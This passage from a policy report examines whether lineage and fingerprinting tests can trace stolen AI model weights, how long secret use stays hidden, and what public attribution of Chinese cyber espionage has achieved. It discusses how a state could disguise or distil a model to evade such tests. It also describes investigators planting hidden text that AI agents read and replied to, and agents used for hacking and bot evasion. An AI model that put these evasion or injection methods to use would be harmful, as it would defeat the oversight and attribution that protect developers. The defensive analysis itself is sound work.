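The comparison somewhat understated the performance of ATTNDIFF, which does better with a stricter cut-off. Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University used 36 derivatives and 33 unrelated models in their own evaluation. At a cut-off of 0.9, they identified 28 of the derivatives with no false positives. At 0.25, they identified all 36 but also flagged eight unrelated models. An examiner who tunes the cut-off on one set of models can therefore get very different error rates on another.

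Models trained on similar text come to resemble each other, which is part of the problem. Tang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.69 between the internal representations of seven unrelated models. When they reset the models' weights to random values, the average fell to 0.46. Leading developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may also look related.

When an investigator screens many products and few contain a stolen model, even a 1% false positive rate means that most flagged products don't contain one. If one of 1,000 AI products contained a stolen model, a test with Stemma's measured rates would probably flag it, along with about ten others. Each flagged product would then have only about an 8% chance of containing the stolen model. The investigator would need a second kind of evidence, such as a weight comparison, before accusing anyone.

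Comparing one suspect with many possible sources also makes a false match more likely. If each of 50 independent comparisons has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 39%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests became less accurate as the number of candidates grew. The paper proposes a test that considers all the candidates together and picks out any that are unusually close to the suspect. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, this test listed both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. The experiments covered 455 models, none with more than 3 billion parameters.

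An accused government may also say that the accuser rigged the test. *SELF* shows that an examiner can do this with an older test by choosing the inputs, which in one case raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95%. A test that uses only the weights avoids this problem, and with other tests a neutral laboratory could choose the inputs.

### How ordinary changes affect the result

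Most people who modify a model want it to do something better or more cheaply, and any effect on its fingerprint is accidental. The table shows how two tests performed after such changes. Pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation (storing them less precisely) are kinds of compression.

| Change | *SELF*: distance (match below 24) | Tang and colleagues: average similarity (match from 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
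| Fine-tuning | 0.5 to 21.0 | 1.00 |
| Pruning | 2.8 to 23.3 | 0.91 |
| Quantisation | 0.004 to 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Merging | 2.1 to 2.2 | 0.81 |

Heavy fine-tuning used to be a serious obstacle to lineage tests. Tang and colleagues found that the similarity score from an older weight-based test fell from 0.99 for a model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens to 0.02 for one fine-tuned on 700 billion. The SELF distance for the second model was only 12.7. The largest distance in the table for a fine-tuned model is 21.0, for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer retrained extensively for programming.

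Pruning came closest to defeating SELF. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model pruned to 1.3 billion had a distance of 23.3, just inside the cut-off. When its makers trained it further to restore its abilities, the distance fell to 16.8. This is encouraging because a thief who prunes a model that heavily will usually want to repair it.

SELF linked one merged model to all three of its parents, but it failed to link another to a TinyLlama model that made up only a small share of it. Missing such a small share of a stolen model might matter less, because the merged model may have gained little from it.

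The Stemma benchmark includes fine-tuned, merged and quantised models, but Zhang and colleagues give one detection rate for all of them, so the average could hide a weakness against one kind of change.

Published comparisons between tests also need caution. *SELF* repeats an earlier paper's result for one older test, which gave WizardMath, a descendant of Llama 2, a similarity of 0.025. The Zhejiang team and Tang et al. each ran the same test on a WizardMath model and got more than 0.99.

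### Why distillation is the hardest case

A student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's answers inherits none of the teacher's weights. Its weights start from different random values, and its architecture may also differ, so a test that compares weights can't detect that it was derived from the teacher.

*SELF* tested FuseLLM-7B, which started as a copy of Llama 2 and then learned from the outputs of two other models, OpenLlama 2 and MPT. The test put it at a distance of 0.44 from Llama 2, an obvious match, but at 56.5 and 44.6 from the other two, well inside the range for unrelated models. The researchers accept that a negative result doesn't rule out that a model learned from another's outputs.

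ATTNDIFF gave FuseLLM-7B similarities of about 0.8 with the same two models. These scores are weak evidence of lineage, because unrelated models averaged 0.75 on that test in the comparison by Tang and colleagues.

Claims that a test works on distilled models can also mislead. Many models with "distilled" in their names are existing models that a developer fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, made one by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its R1 model. SELF easily matches the result to Qwen, whose weights it inherited, but that doesn't show whether the test could identify R1 as the teacher. The distilled models in the Stemma benchmark were made the same way.

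A query-based test might still work on a real student, which could pick up some of its teacher's odd mistakes along with its abilities. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. Even a reliable test would not prove theft, since ordinary customers can distil a model too. A state that steals a model and wants to profit from it openly could therefore release only a distilled student. It would have to pay for the extra training and would probably lose some quality, but it would face little risk from present tests.

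### Disguise by a capable opponent

A state that wants to hide a model's origin would try to defeat the tests. It could assign a team to the job for months, give it plenty of chips, and have it run every published test on the model before release. Trying a test on a derivative that a hobbyist fine-tuned for mathematics gives little evidence of how the test would perform against such a team.

Zhang and colleagues at Oxford assumed that a suspect model's owner might know how Stemma works, but they did not test it against an owner who adapts the model to evade it. They expect private question sets to help against such an owner, because their own questions come mainly from one public exam.

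Other researchers have played the opponent against their own tests:

- For *SELF*, the researchers assumed full knowledge of the method and altered Llama2-7B to escape it. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become almost useless.
- Tang and colleagues altered two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, over 1,000 training steps. Similarity collapsed on the prompts that the simulated attacker had, but stayed above the cut-off on prompts that the owner had kept private.
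- Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang tried one pair of models for 96 steps. The attack lowered similarity on some leaked prompts to 0.74, but on a fresh set it never fell below 0.988.

These results support keeping the prompts secret and replacing any that leak. They are weak evidence about what a state could do, because each test's inventors ran the attacks on it themselves, with tiny budgets. The Zhejiang team describe their experiment as a pilot that does not establish robustness against unrestricted attacks. Their altered models still predicted text well, so evading a test doesn't always ruin a model.

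A thief disguising a stolen model can't see an examiner's private prompts. Disguising it also takes time, and the model loses most of its lead within months. If the disguise takes two of those months or makes the model less capable, the test has lowered the value of the theft even if it never identifies the model.

In the worked example, *d* is the chance that a test recognises a derivative that has surfaced, and its value is therefore quite uncertain. On undisguised models, SELF and Stemma both exceed the threshold of about 79% above which the thief preferred secrecy. Against a determined state, *d* could easily be lower.

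### Natural fingerprints and planted marks

The tests so far rely on natural fingerprints, traits that a model acquires during ordinary training. A developer can also plant a mark, for instance by making the model memorise a secret random string. Banerjee's hidden passphrase is such a mark.

A planted mark can give much clearer evidence than a natural fingerprint. If the secret is a random 20-digit number, an unrelated model has about one chance in a hundred billion billion of producing it by accident. An investigator could therefore screen thousands of products with almost no risk of a false positive, even among models trained on similar data. A developer could also put a different mark in each copy of the weights to learn which data centre a stolen copy came from. Natural fingerprints can't distinguish between copies, because identical copies have identical fingerprints.

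A developer has to plant a watermark in the model before the theft, so this method can't help trace weights that have already been stolen. Zhang and colleagues note that planting marks can make a model slightly worse or open new security holes, and that someone who targets a mark may be able to erase it. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks in a model. Another common kind of watermark nudges the choice of words as the developer's server generates text. It is no use for tracing stolen weights, because a thief who runs them elsewhere can leave that step out.

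Proving the result in public is also awkward. If the developer reveals the secret string, thieves with other copies know what to look for. If it keeps the string secret, outsiders have to take its word that the mark existed before the accusation. Depositing a sealed record of the mark with a neutral laboratory in advance would solve the second problem, and using several marks would let the developer reveal one and keep the others secret.

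The training-order test used by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on the random order of the training data, so the examiner can calculate the chance of a coincidental match. Every shuffled training run has such an order, so the developer doesn't have to plant anything and only needs to keep a record of the order. The developer can also let outsiders check the result without revealing all its data, for example by disclosing only the order in which the Wikipedia articles appeared.

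Planting a mark probably costs little compared with securing a data centre, so a developer has little reason not to use both a planted mark and the model's natural fingerprint. Someone who wants to disguise the model would then have to defeat both.

### What would settle the question

Evidence from a blind trial on models of frontier size is missing. Tang and colleagues calculate how much storage their fingerprint would need for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, but don't report how accurately the test would recognise Kimi K2's derivatives.

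In such a trial, a developer would lend a recent model to a skilled opposing team with a realistic budget, perhaps several months and a few thousand chips. The team would try to hide the model's origin while keeping it useful. Examiners would then receive a mix of disguised derivatives, independent models and models distilled from the original, without knowing how many of each. They would have to set their cut-offs in advance. They would first examine text from the models, then query them, and finally inspect their weights.

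Measuring detection this way would be expensive but feasible. If the examiners recognised all of 20 disguised derivatives, they could be 95% confident that their true detection rate against that team was above 86%. The false positive rate is harder to measure, because showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 unrelated models without a mistake, and far fewer independent frontier models exist. Tests that calculate the chance of a coincidence from a random training order or a random planted string avoid most of this difficulty, so they are worth including.

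The opposing team should also report how much time and computing the disguise took and how much ability the model lost, because a state would weigh those losses against the value of the theft. A government institute could publish the rates and keep the team's methods secret, so that foreign officials would have some reason to trust the tests without learning how to beat them.

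## Whether secret use stays secret

The worked example used a one-in-ten chance that a secretly used model surfaces, but nobody has measured that chance. It depends on where the state runs the model, how many people handle it and how long the state keeps it.

### Finding the break-in and finding the copy

A developer can learn of a theft without ever seeing the stolen model again, for example by finding a large transfer in its logs or because an employee admits to helping. A lineage test cannot help the investigation until a suspect model turns up, which may happen years later or never.

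Some thieves are easy to notice. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Google's security researchers described a group that stole drug research and an AI model from a healthcare organisation, then demanded money not to publish them. The group had to reveal the theft to profit from it. Criminals who wanted a pre-release Claude model were nearly as conspicuous. They attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and failed to reach it, according to *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026).

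Espionage groups are more patient. One such group, which has links to China and which Google calls UNC6508, seeks unpublished AI research at North American academic, medical and military institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group had kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. An intruder who copied a frontier model in the first week of such an operation could use it until it was out of date without the victim noticing.

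A lineage test is more useful if the developer has already found the break-in. A developer that knows which version leaked can compare suspect models with that version alone, which avoids many of the false matches that come from checking a long list of sources. A match can also prompt the developer to recheck its old logs, if it has kept them.

### How a hidden model could get out

What outsiders can test depends on how the model reaches them.

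| Route | What outsiders would probably get | Tests that could run |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor or ally shares or loses a copy | Weights, or a service that answers questions | All with weights, otherwise query and text tests |
| An insider leaks or defects | Testimony, occasionally weights | None on testimony, all with weights |
| Foreign spies get in | Messages, occasionally weights | None on messages about the model, all with weights |
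| Someone captures equipment | Weights, if the model ran on the device | All |
| An operation leaves traces | Text and code | Text tests |
| A company sells the model later | Answers to questions, or published weights | Query and text tests, or all |

Each contractor with a copy of the weights is another possible source of a leak, but contractors can also keep secrets for years. In August 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The group that built them worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army. Lee (2026), an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, writes in the opinion article *Dark models* that the group operated from May 2018 until June 2026. Seizing a domain gives investigators control of an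 internet address but not the files on a computer in Nanjing, so a similar seizure wouldn't give them any weights to test.

Insiders are more likely to reveal that a model is being used secretly than to smuggle out a copy of it. Osawa reports in *Tencent's New Model Shows Improvement, Partly Thanks to Anthropic*, citing two people, that Tencent employees used Claude to help evaluate and fine-tune the company's Hy3 model. That case involved a commercial company, whose staff risk much less by talking to a reporter than intelligence officers would. Testimony can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't run a lineage test on it. A defector could carry out a compressed copy of the model on a portable drive, unless the state guards its stolen copy with the same data caps and two-person rules that developers use.

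A foreign government's spies might steal the copy back, and the developer could then run every available test on it. But publishing the result would be awkward for that government, because it would have to explain how it got the suspect model. It can publish a lineage result without exposing intelligence sources only when the model came from somewhere public, such as a product on sale.

Google suspects that the hacking group UNC6508 has installed openly published models on cloud networks it had already breached. This lets the attackers use the victim's computing power and, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), makes the activity harder to detect. But it leaves the weights on machines that the victim can inspect. If one of those models were stolen, an investigator could copy the file and compare it with the original. A careful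 intelligence service would presumably install only openly published models on breached networks and keep stolen ones on its own computers.

Outsiders would get the easiest access to the model if the state later used it commercially. But the state controls when that happens, and it can wait until the model has lost most of its value for spying or release a distilled student model instead.

### Identifying a model from its traces

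A model that a state keeps on its own systems may still write the phishing emails, scripts and commands that its operators use. These traces are poorly suited to the text tests of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which needed either millions of tokens or the developer's help with retraining, even for an unaltered model. Scripts also give a model little choice in what to write, and attackers may mix the output of several models with text and code they wrote themselves.

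In a case from October 2026, Perez, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced a large group of AI agents to Tencent's cloud within a week of the agents' first burst of activity, but did not settle which model was behind them. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* describes how the agents had been trying to extract facts about Chinese parks and zoos from Amap, Alibaba's map service, and to get around its defences against bots. The agents ran some of their code through urlquery.net, a security-scanning site with public records. The label "claude" appeared on 211 of those records, but the code looked like the work of Tencent's Hy4 or GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

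The investigators then questioned the agents while they were running. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investigators put text on their own website, invisible to people but readable by agents, offering to fetch data. Several agents replied. When the investigators asked one which model it was, it answered only that it was an automated research agent. It later named its Tencent computing environment but refused to give technical details.

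Tencent soon acknowledged the agents. It said it was using them to evaluate other companies' models and that its own Hunyuan models, which include Hy4, were not responsible, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). GLM would fit that account, but nobody has publicly confirmed which model the agents used, even though outsiders found the operator within days and exchanged messages with the agents.

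The hidden text is still a promising technique, because an investigator could use it to try to ask agents the multiple-choice questions from the Stemma test, instead of only collecting the traces they leave. But Tencent had apparently made little effort to hide these agents, and an intelligence service would be more likely to filter what its agents read and send.

Investigators can also overlook public evidence for months. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published on 23 September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues found agent activity on that site going back to at least 6 March. They tied some of it to OpenAI without a lineage test, by comparing its targets, methods and timing with those of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged.

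The firmest identifications have come from developers that could see their own customers' requests. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic exposed an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which a suspected Chinese state group had Claude do "about 80-90%" of the tactical work by itself. In September 2026, Riley reports, Anthropic described a hacking operation against Ukrainian officials and linked it to a known Russian espionage group. Anthropic knew the model was Claude because the hackers were using Anthropic's service.

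### Does AI make Chinese attacks harder to trace?

Lee argues that cyberattacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their models. One of Lee's main examples is an attack on Taiwan in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, couldn't determine which model the agents used.

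The point about reporting is convincing and applies even more strongly to stolen weights. The maker of an open model could at least monitor customers who use its own servers, but the owner of a stolen model can't see how the thief uses it. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI abilities or conventional methods.

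Lee's evidence is weaker on whether the attackers themselves have become harder to find. The Taiwan attack became public about six weeks after it happened. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, had been watching Chinese state-affiliated groups and named DeepSeek as one of the models they used. The Nanjing contractor's group, which Lee also discusses, built its scanning tools with human engineers and lasted eight years, so a long run before exposure isn't new. Taiwan logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, but those counts exclude any attempts that defenders missed.

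AI could make hacking operations easier or harder to detect. An agent that works for four days leaves more text and more network traffic than a careful human who types a few commands. But Lawfare reports that a group called SilkParasite is using AI to write more families of malware, so that the discovery of one does less damage to the rest. Showing which effect is larger would require comparing how long similar operations lasted before and after the hackers adopted AI. Lee's examples show only that investigators can find an attack, and sometimes the attacker, without learning which model took part.

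### Two things the Soviet Union copied

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a very similar bomb in August 1949. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, which showed that the Soviet Union had a bomb but not that Fuchs had helped. Investigators identified Fuchs through old Soviet intelligence messages that American codebreakers had begun to read in the Venona project. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the test, but the United States did not publish the Venona messages until 1995.

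The exposure did not depend on anyone examining the bomb. People who steal AI models also send messages and have colleagues who may talk, so deleting the weights doesn't remove the risk of exposure.

The comparison has limits. Fuchs passed on knowledge, which resembles a developer's research secrets more than its weights, and Soviet engineers needed four more years and a huge industrial effort to use it. A thief with a model file could run it within days. Hackers may also not need an insider like Fuchs, so fewer people could confess. The codebreakers succeeded because Soviet clerks had reused encryption keys, a mistake that a modern intelligence service may not repeat.

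Observers recognised the Soviet Tu-4 bomber as a copy by its resemblance to the American B-29, which is much closer to how a lineage test works. Three B-29s had landed in the Soviet Union in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 in every detail.

Early clues to the project appeared in 1946, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. Soviet officials tried to buy B-29 wheels, tires and brakes, and in November a German newspaper reported the project. Most aviation experts rejected the newspaper story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward.

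Three Tu-4s flew over a Moscow air show on 3 August 1947. Western observers at first took them for the three captured B-29s, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Then a passenger version, the Tu-70, flew past, and they had to accept that the Soviet Union could build the aircraft itself. The Tu-70 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it had a Soviet body on the wings and tail of a dismantled B-29, according to Ingenium.

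The observers could identify the copy only because the Soviet government chose to display it. Being recognised did not hurt the programme much, since more than 270 Tu-4s were in service by 1950. A government that wants rivals to fear its new ability may likewise accept that they will work out where it came from.

A hidden AI model would be harder to spot than the Soviet copy of the B-29. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had American bombers, but a developer may not know that anyone has its weights. Copying the B-29 involved about 900 factories and research institutes, any of which might have given the project away, while a stolen model needs only a data centre. Analysts also can't tell from a model's strong performance where it came from. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks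 it "quite possible" that China privately has very good models of its own. Analysts who saw a sudden improvement in Chinese hacking might therefore wrongly suspect theft or wrongly rule it out.

### When exposure comes too late

The delay before exposure varies enormously, and what comes to light varies too.

| Case | Approximate delay | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's agents, 2026 | 6 days | The operator, but not the model |
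| AI attack on Taiwan, 2026 | 6 weeks | The attack, but not the model |
| OpenAI's agents on urlquery.net, 2026 | At least 6 months | The developer, for some of the activity |
| Tu-4, from Stalin's order to the air show | 2 years | The copy |
| Fuchs, from the bomb description to the confession | 4½ years | The theft |

The list is biased towards short delays because it can include only secrets that came out. The quickest discoveries also involved agents acting on other people's websites or networks. A model that sorts intercepted emails or helps researchers inside a closed building leaves no traces on outsiders' systems.

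A few months make a large difference to the value of stolen weights. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios. If a stolen model is most valuable on the first day and its value falls steadily to nothing over six months, the state has had three-quarters of the benefit after three months. Attacks can also finish quickly. International Business Times describes one in which hackers breached a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal passwords and keys in less than six hours.

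A constant small risk of discovery adds up too slowly to deter secret theft. If a secret model has a 1% chance of surfacing each month, the chance is about 6% over six months, 21% over two years and 45% over five. In the worked example, a 45% chance of surfacing would produce an expected penalty of about 2.9, well short of the 8 needed to stop secret theft. Even that figure assumes officials care as much about a punishment five years away as about one next week, and most would probably care less.

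Late exposure can still harm a state. A state that needs a new model every few months may be using the same way into the developer's network each time, and an old copy could lead investigators to that way in. A state that used the stolen model to build products could also lose customers years later. Neither risk matters much to a state that steals once and deletes the model.

On this evidence, secret use seems to have less than a one in ten chance of coming to light within six months if the service runs the model only on its own computers and gives few people access to it. The chance may rise above one in ten over ten years, because old messages, defectors and careless contractors have often exposed other secrets. Both estimates are rough guesses.

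### Evidence that would narrow the estimate

Developers could tell a government body, in confidence, about every theft or attempted theft of weights and how long each intruder had access. These reports would show how often developers detect a theft from logs alone. They would not include thefts that nobody noticed, so the government could also hire teams to try to copy a harmless file of similar size to the weights and count how many succeed without setting off an alarm.

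Investigators could save every model file they find on a breached network and compare it with known models. If a hundred recovered files all matched freely downloadable models, that would be good evidence that hackers rarely put stolen models on the networks they breach. It would be much weaker evidence about models that never leave a state's own data centres. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, now scans the internet every day for exposed copies of 15 AI attack tools, according to its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Such scans might lead investigators to more model files.

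A blind trial of lineage tests could also simulate attacks and then give examiners only what a real victim might recover. This would show how much text investigators need and whether tricks like the hidden offer to Tencent's agents still work when the operator expects them.

The hardest figure to estimate is how often states keep this kind of secret permanently. Historians can compare opened archives with what foreign governments knew at the time, as they have for Soviet espionage, and count the operations that went undetected. Those figures would come from an age of paper files and human couriers, but they would include some successes that a list of exposed cases omits.

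## What public attribution has done to state cyber espionage

At best, a lineage test gives a government a finding it can publish. Security companies and governments have published findings about state hackers for over a decade, and how those states reacted is a rough guide to what proving a model's lineage might achieve. The United States has the longest record of publishing such findings with China. Americans have named Chinese army units, displayed officers' photographs and filed criminal charges, and between 2014 and 2016 Chinese hacking appeared to fall by about 90%. Much of the argument over whether exposure deters espionage is about what caused that fall.

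### From quiet complaints to a named army unit

In 2005 American newspapers reported that a group of hackers known as Titan Rain had broken into government and defence-industry networks, and that evidence pointed to China's army. The US government said little in public about this or later intrusions.

That began to change in January 2010, when Google announced that intruders from China had entered its systems. The campaign, called Operation Aurora, mainly hit technology and defence companies. Part of it looked like ordinary spying, since the hackers reportedly targeted the system Gmail used to carry out surveillance orders, which could have told them which accounts American investigators were watching. But they also took source code that companies used in their products, and American politicians were already worried that China was stealing on behalf of its own industry.

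In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a group it called APT1. Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to the Chinese army's Unit 61398 and named some of its officers.

The report had no visible effect on the hacking. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022), a University of California dissertation on whether criminal charges deter hackers, recounts that a Mandiant representative saw "no change" two months later. Hackers hid malicious software in copies of the report. Barack Obama raised the subject with Xi Jinping in June 2013, September 2013 and March 2014, but the number of intrusions stayed much the same. Meanwhile, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had given China an easy reply to American complaints.

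### Charges, a promise and a steep fall

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398 for stealing from companies that included Westinghouse and US Steel. Keitner (2019) reports in *Attribution by Indictment* that each officer faced 31 counts and that the department put their photographs on "wanted" posters. China accused the United States of fabricating the facts and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues.

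A month later Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which files to take on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-35 fighter. The arrest got far less publicity than the charges against the officers, but *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites later reporting that Chinese officials thought it more significant. Unlike the officers, Su was in custody, and he later pleaded guilty.

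The pressure grew in April 2015, when Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, Xi and Obama promised not to support commercial cyber theft.

Nine months later, the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the best public measurement of what had happened. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 break-ins by these groups to victims' networks since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report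 says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its promise.

FireEye's figures cover only the intrusions that its products and investigators came across, mostly at its own customers. Its chart also counts intrusions active in each month, so a hacker who stayed inside a network for half a year would appear in six monthly totals. A fall in the chart may therefore partly reflect victims removing old intruders, as well as fewer new ones getting in. FireEye also sold protection against these groups and owned the company that had exposed APT1, so it had some interest in the idea that exposure works. Its conclusion was fairly modest, though, since it listed public exposure as one cause among several.

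### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014. That timing rules out some explanations as the original cause.

| Possible cause | Date | Fit with the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's APT1 report | February 2013 | No decline for over a year |
| Charges against five officers | 19 May 2014 | Close to the start |
| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | Too late to start it |
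| Obama–Xi agreement | 25 September 2015 | Too late to start it |
| Xi's anti-corruption drive | From January 2013 | Overlaps all of it |
| New military branch for cyber operations | 31 December 2015 | After most of it |
| Better concealment by hackers | Unknown | Could account for any part |

The agreement gets more credit for the decline than it deserves. FireEye's monthly count had already fallen from 60 or 70 in 2014 to below ten by the autumn of 2015, according to a 2016 Lawfare article. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline, but it may have helped to produce the agreement.

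Nguyen argues that the criminal charges reduced Chinese intrusions. Mandiant had already published much the same evidence, and Obama had complained to Xi several times, without result. The charges added the label of criminal, and the largest monthly drop in FireEye's chart falls between April and May 2014. But the Justice Department didn't announce the charges until 19 May. If the chart counts every intrusion active at any time in a month, the May figure includes more than two weeks before the announcement, so much of the drop must have come before the charges. If it counts only intrusions still active at the end of the month, the timing fits Nguyen's argument. Either way, the argument relies heavily on one month of one company's data.

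Changes inside China are a serious rival explanation for the decline. Xi was bringing the military's scattered hacking units under tighter control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. The groups FireEye followed included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and some had probably been stealing for their own profit. Those people had good reason to stop, whatever the Americans did. The best-known reform, a new military branch responsible for cyber operations, can't have started the decline because Xi created it only at the end of 2015.

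FireEye saw no sign that the groups had all changed their behaviour together, as they might have if Beijing had ordered a halt. One group kept attacking chemical companies with the same tools. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. A third apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using servers in the United States, presumably to attack victims elsewhere.

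Much of the hacking may also have become harder to detect. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), the American legal scholars Goldsmith and Williams think the likeliest causes of the apparent slowdown are better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelance theft. If Chinese hackers broke into 100 networks a month throughout, but the share FireEye noticed fell from 70% to 7%, its count would drop by 90%. If the real number of break-ins had halved, a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 14% would produce the same drop.

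The real number probably did fall, because the noisy groups that FireEye knew well would have struggled to hide so well so quickly. American pressure probably contributed, especially to Xi's promise. But several plausible causes occurred within the same two years, and nobody can observe what China would have done without the charges. Keitner's judgement that the causation "remains unclear" still seems right.

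### The hacking that followed

In late 2017 and early 2018, American researchers began to report that Chinese theft of trade secrets was rising again. Some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If so, some of the earlier decline may have been a lull during the handover.

The Justice Department kept filing charges. In November 2017 it accused three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, of stealing from Siemens and others. It did not mention the Chinese state in the charges, although researchers had connected the company with the ministry. Boyusec disbanded a month later. In December 2018 the department charged two members of a group called APT10 over a 12-year campaign. They had broken into companies that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave them a way into hundreds of businesses. The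 United States now formally accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement, and twelve allies publicly condemned China's behaviour.

An even larger group of governments attributed a hacking campaign together in 2021. Early that year hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into tens of thousands of servers around the world. In July the United States, Britain and other allies blamed hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security, and the European Union and NATO issued supporting statements. On the same day the Justice Department published charges against four members of another group, APT40. Nguyen treats this episode as a case where a coalition failed to deter.

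The most prominent recent campaigns have been those of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon breaks into systems such as power and water networks, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes May 2023, when American officials publicly warned about the group, as a turning point in how the US government saw the Chinese threat. Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies and could spy on people's calls and messages. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links it to China's Ministry of State Security.

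US authorities now disrupt hacking operations directly as well as publicly blaming those responsible. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, they disabled a network of thousands of hijacked devices in 2024, deleted malicious software from more than 4,000 American computers in 2025 and seized hacking platforms in August 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* that the hackers had used those platforms against targets including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, describes new research showing that Volt Typhoon responded to an earlier operation by building a replacement network. Ferren, Segal and Doshi concluded in *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026)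 that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking.

The evidence for this later period consists of individual cases and official statements, with no monthly count like FireEye's. It shows that major operations continued despite years of public accusations and criminal charges, but not how many more there would have been without them.

### Failure at deterrence, or success at something else?

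Goldsmith and Williams call the strategy of charging Chinese hackers a "magnificent failure". An officer who faces charges can't safely travel to the United States and may suffer embarrassment, while China gains billions of dollars' worth of commercial secrets and a vast store of personal data. They don't see how such minor consequences for individuals could change a decision made at the top of the Chinese government.

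They also argue that charges can encourage more theft. When the United States names a few of the hackers but catches almost none, other states learn that American networks are easy to enter and that the United States won't do much about it.

The comments of James Lewis, a well-known American specialist on cyber policy, reflect how opinion changed. In November 2015 he said that the charges "had an amazing effect in China". By 2024 he thought that naming foreign governments had no effect because they "know you're not going to do anything", according to OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don’t Work* (2024).

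Hinck and Maurer view criminal charges more favourably, mainly because they judge them by aims other than deterrence. They examined 24 cases against 93 foreigners from China, Russia, Iran, Syria and North Korea with known or suspected state backing. Only 6% of the accused, or about six people, had been arrested. Hinck and Maurer accept that charges don't seem to penalise states enough to make them stop, but argue that charges can settle arguments about who carried out an attack, give victims some justice, allow police to seize servers and help allies to act together. They compare the work to policing organised crime, which a single trial isn't expected to end.

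The two sides therefore disagree less about deterrence than about whether the other benefits justify the practice. Keitner thinks allies and the public may be the most important audience, because the accused governments care so little about being shamed. Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* argues for interfering with the hackers' operations instead of bringing charges.

Using criminal charges to settle arguments is promising for stolen weights. Prosecutors need evidence they can show in court, and intercepted messages are often inadmissible or too sensitive to reveal. A lineage result isn't too sensitive to reveal, and it might be admissible. But American prosecutors charge particular people, and a lineage test can't identify who copied the file.

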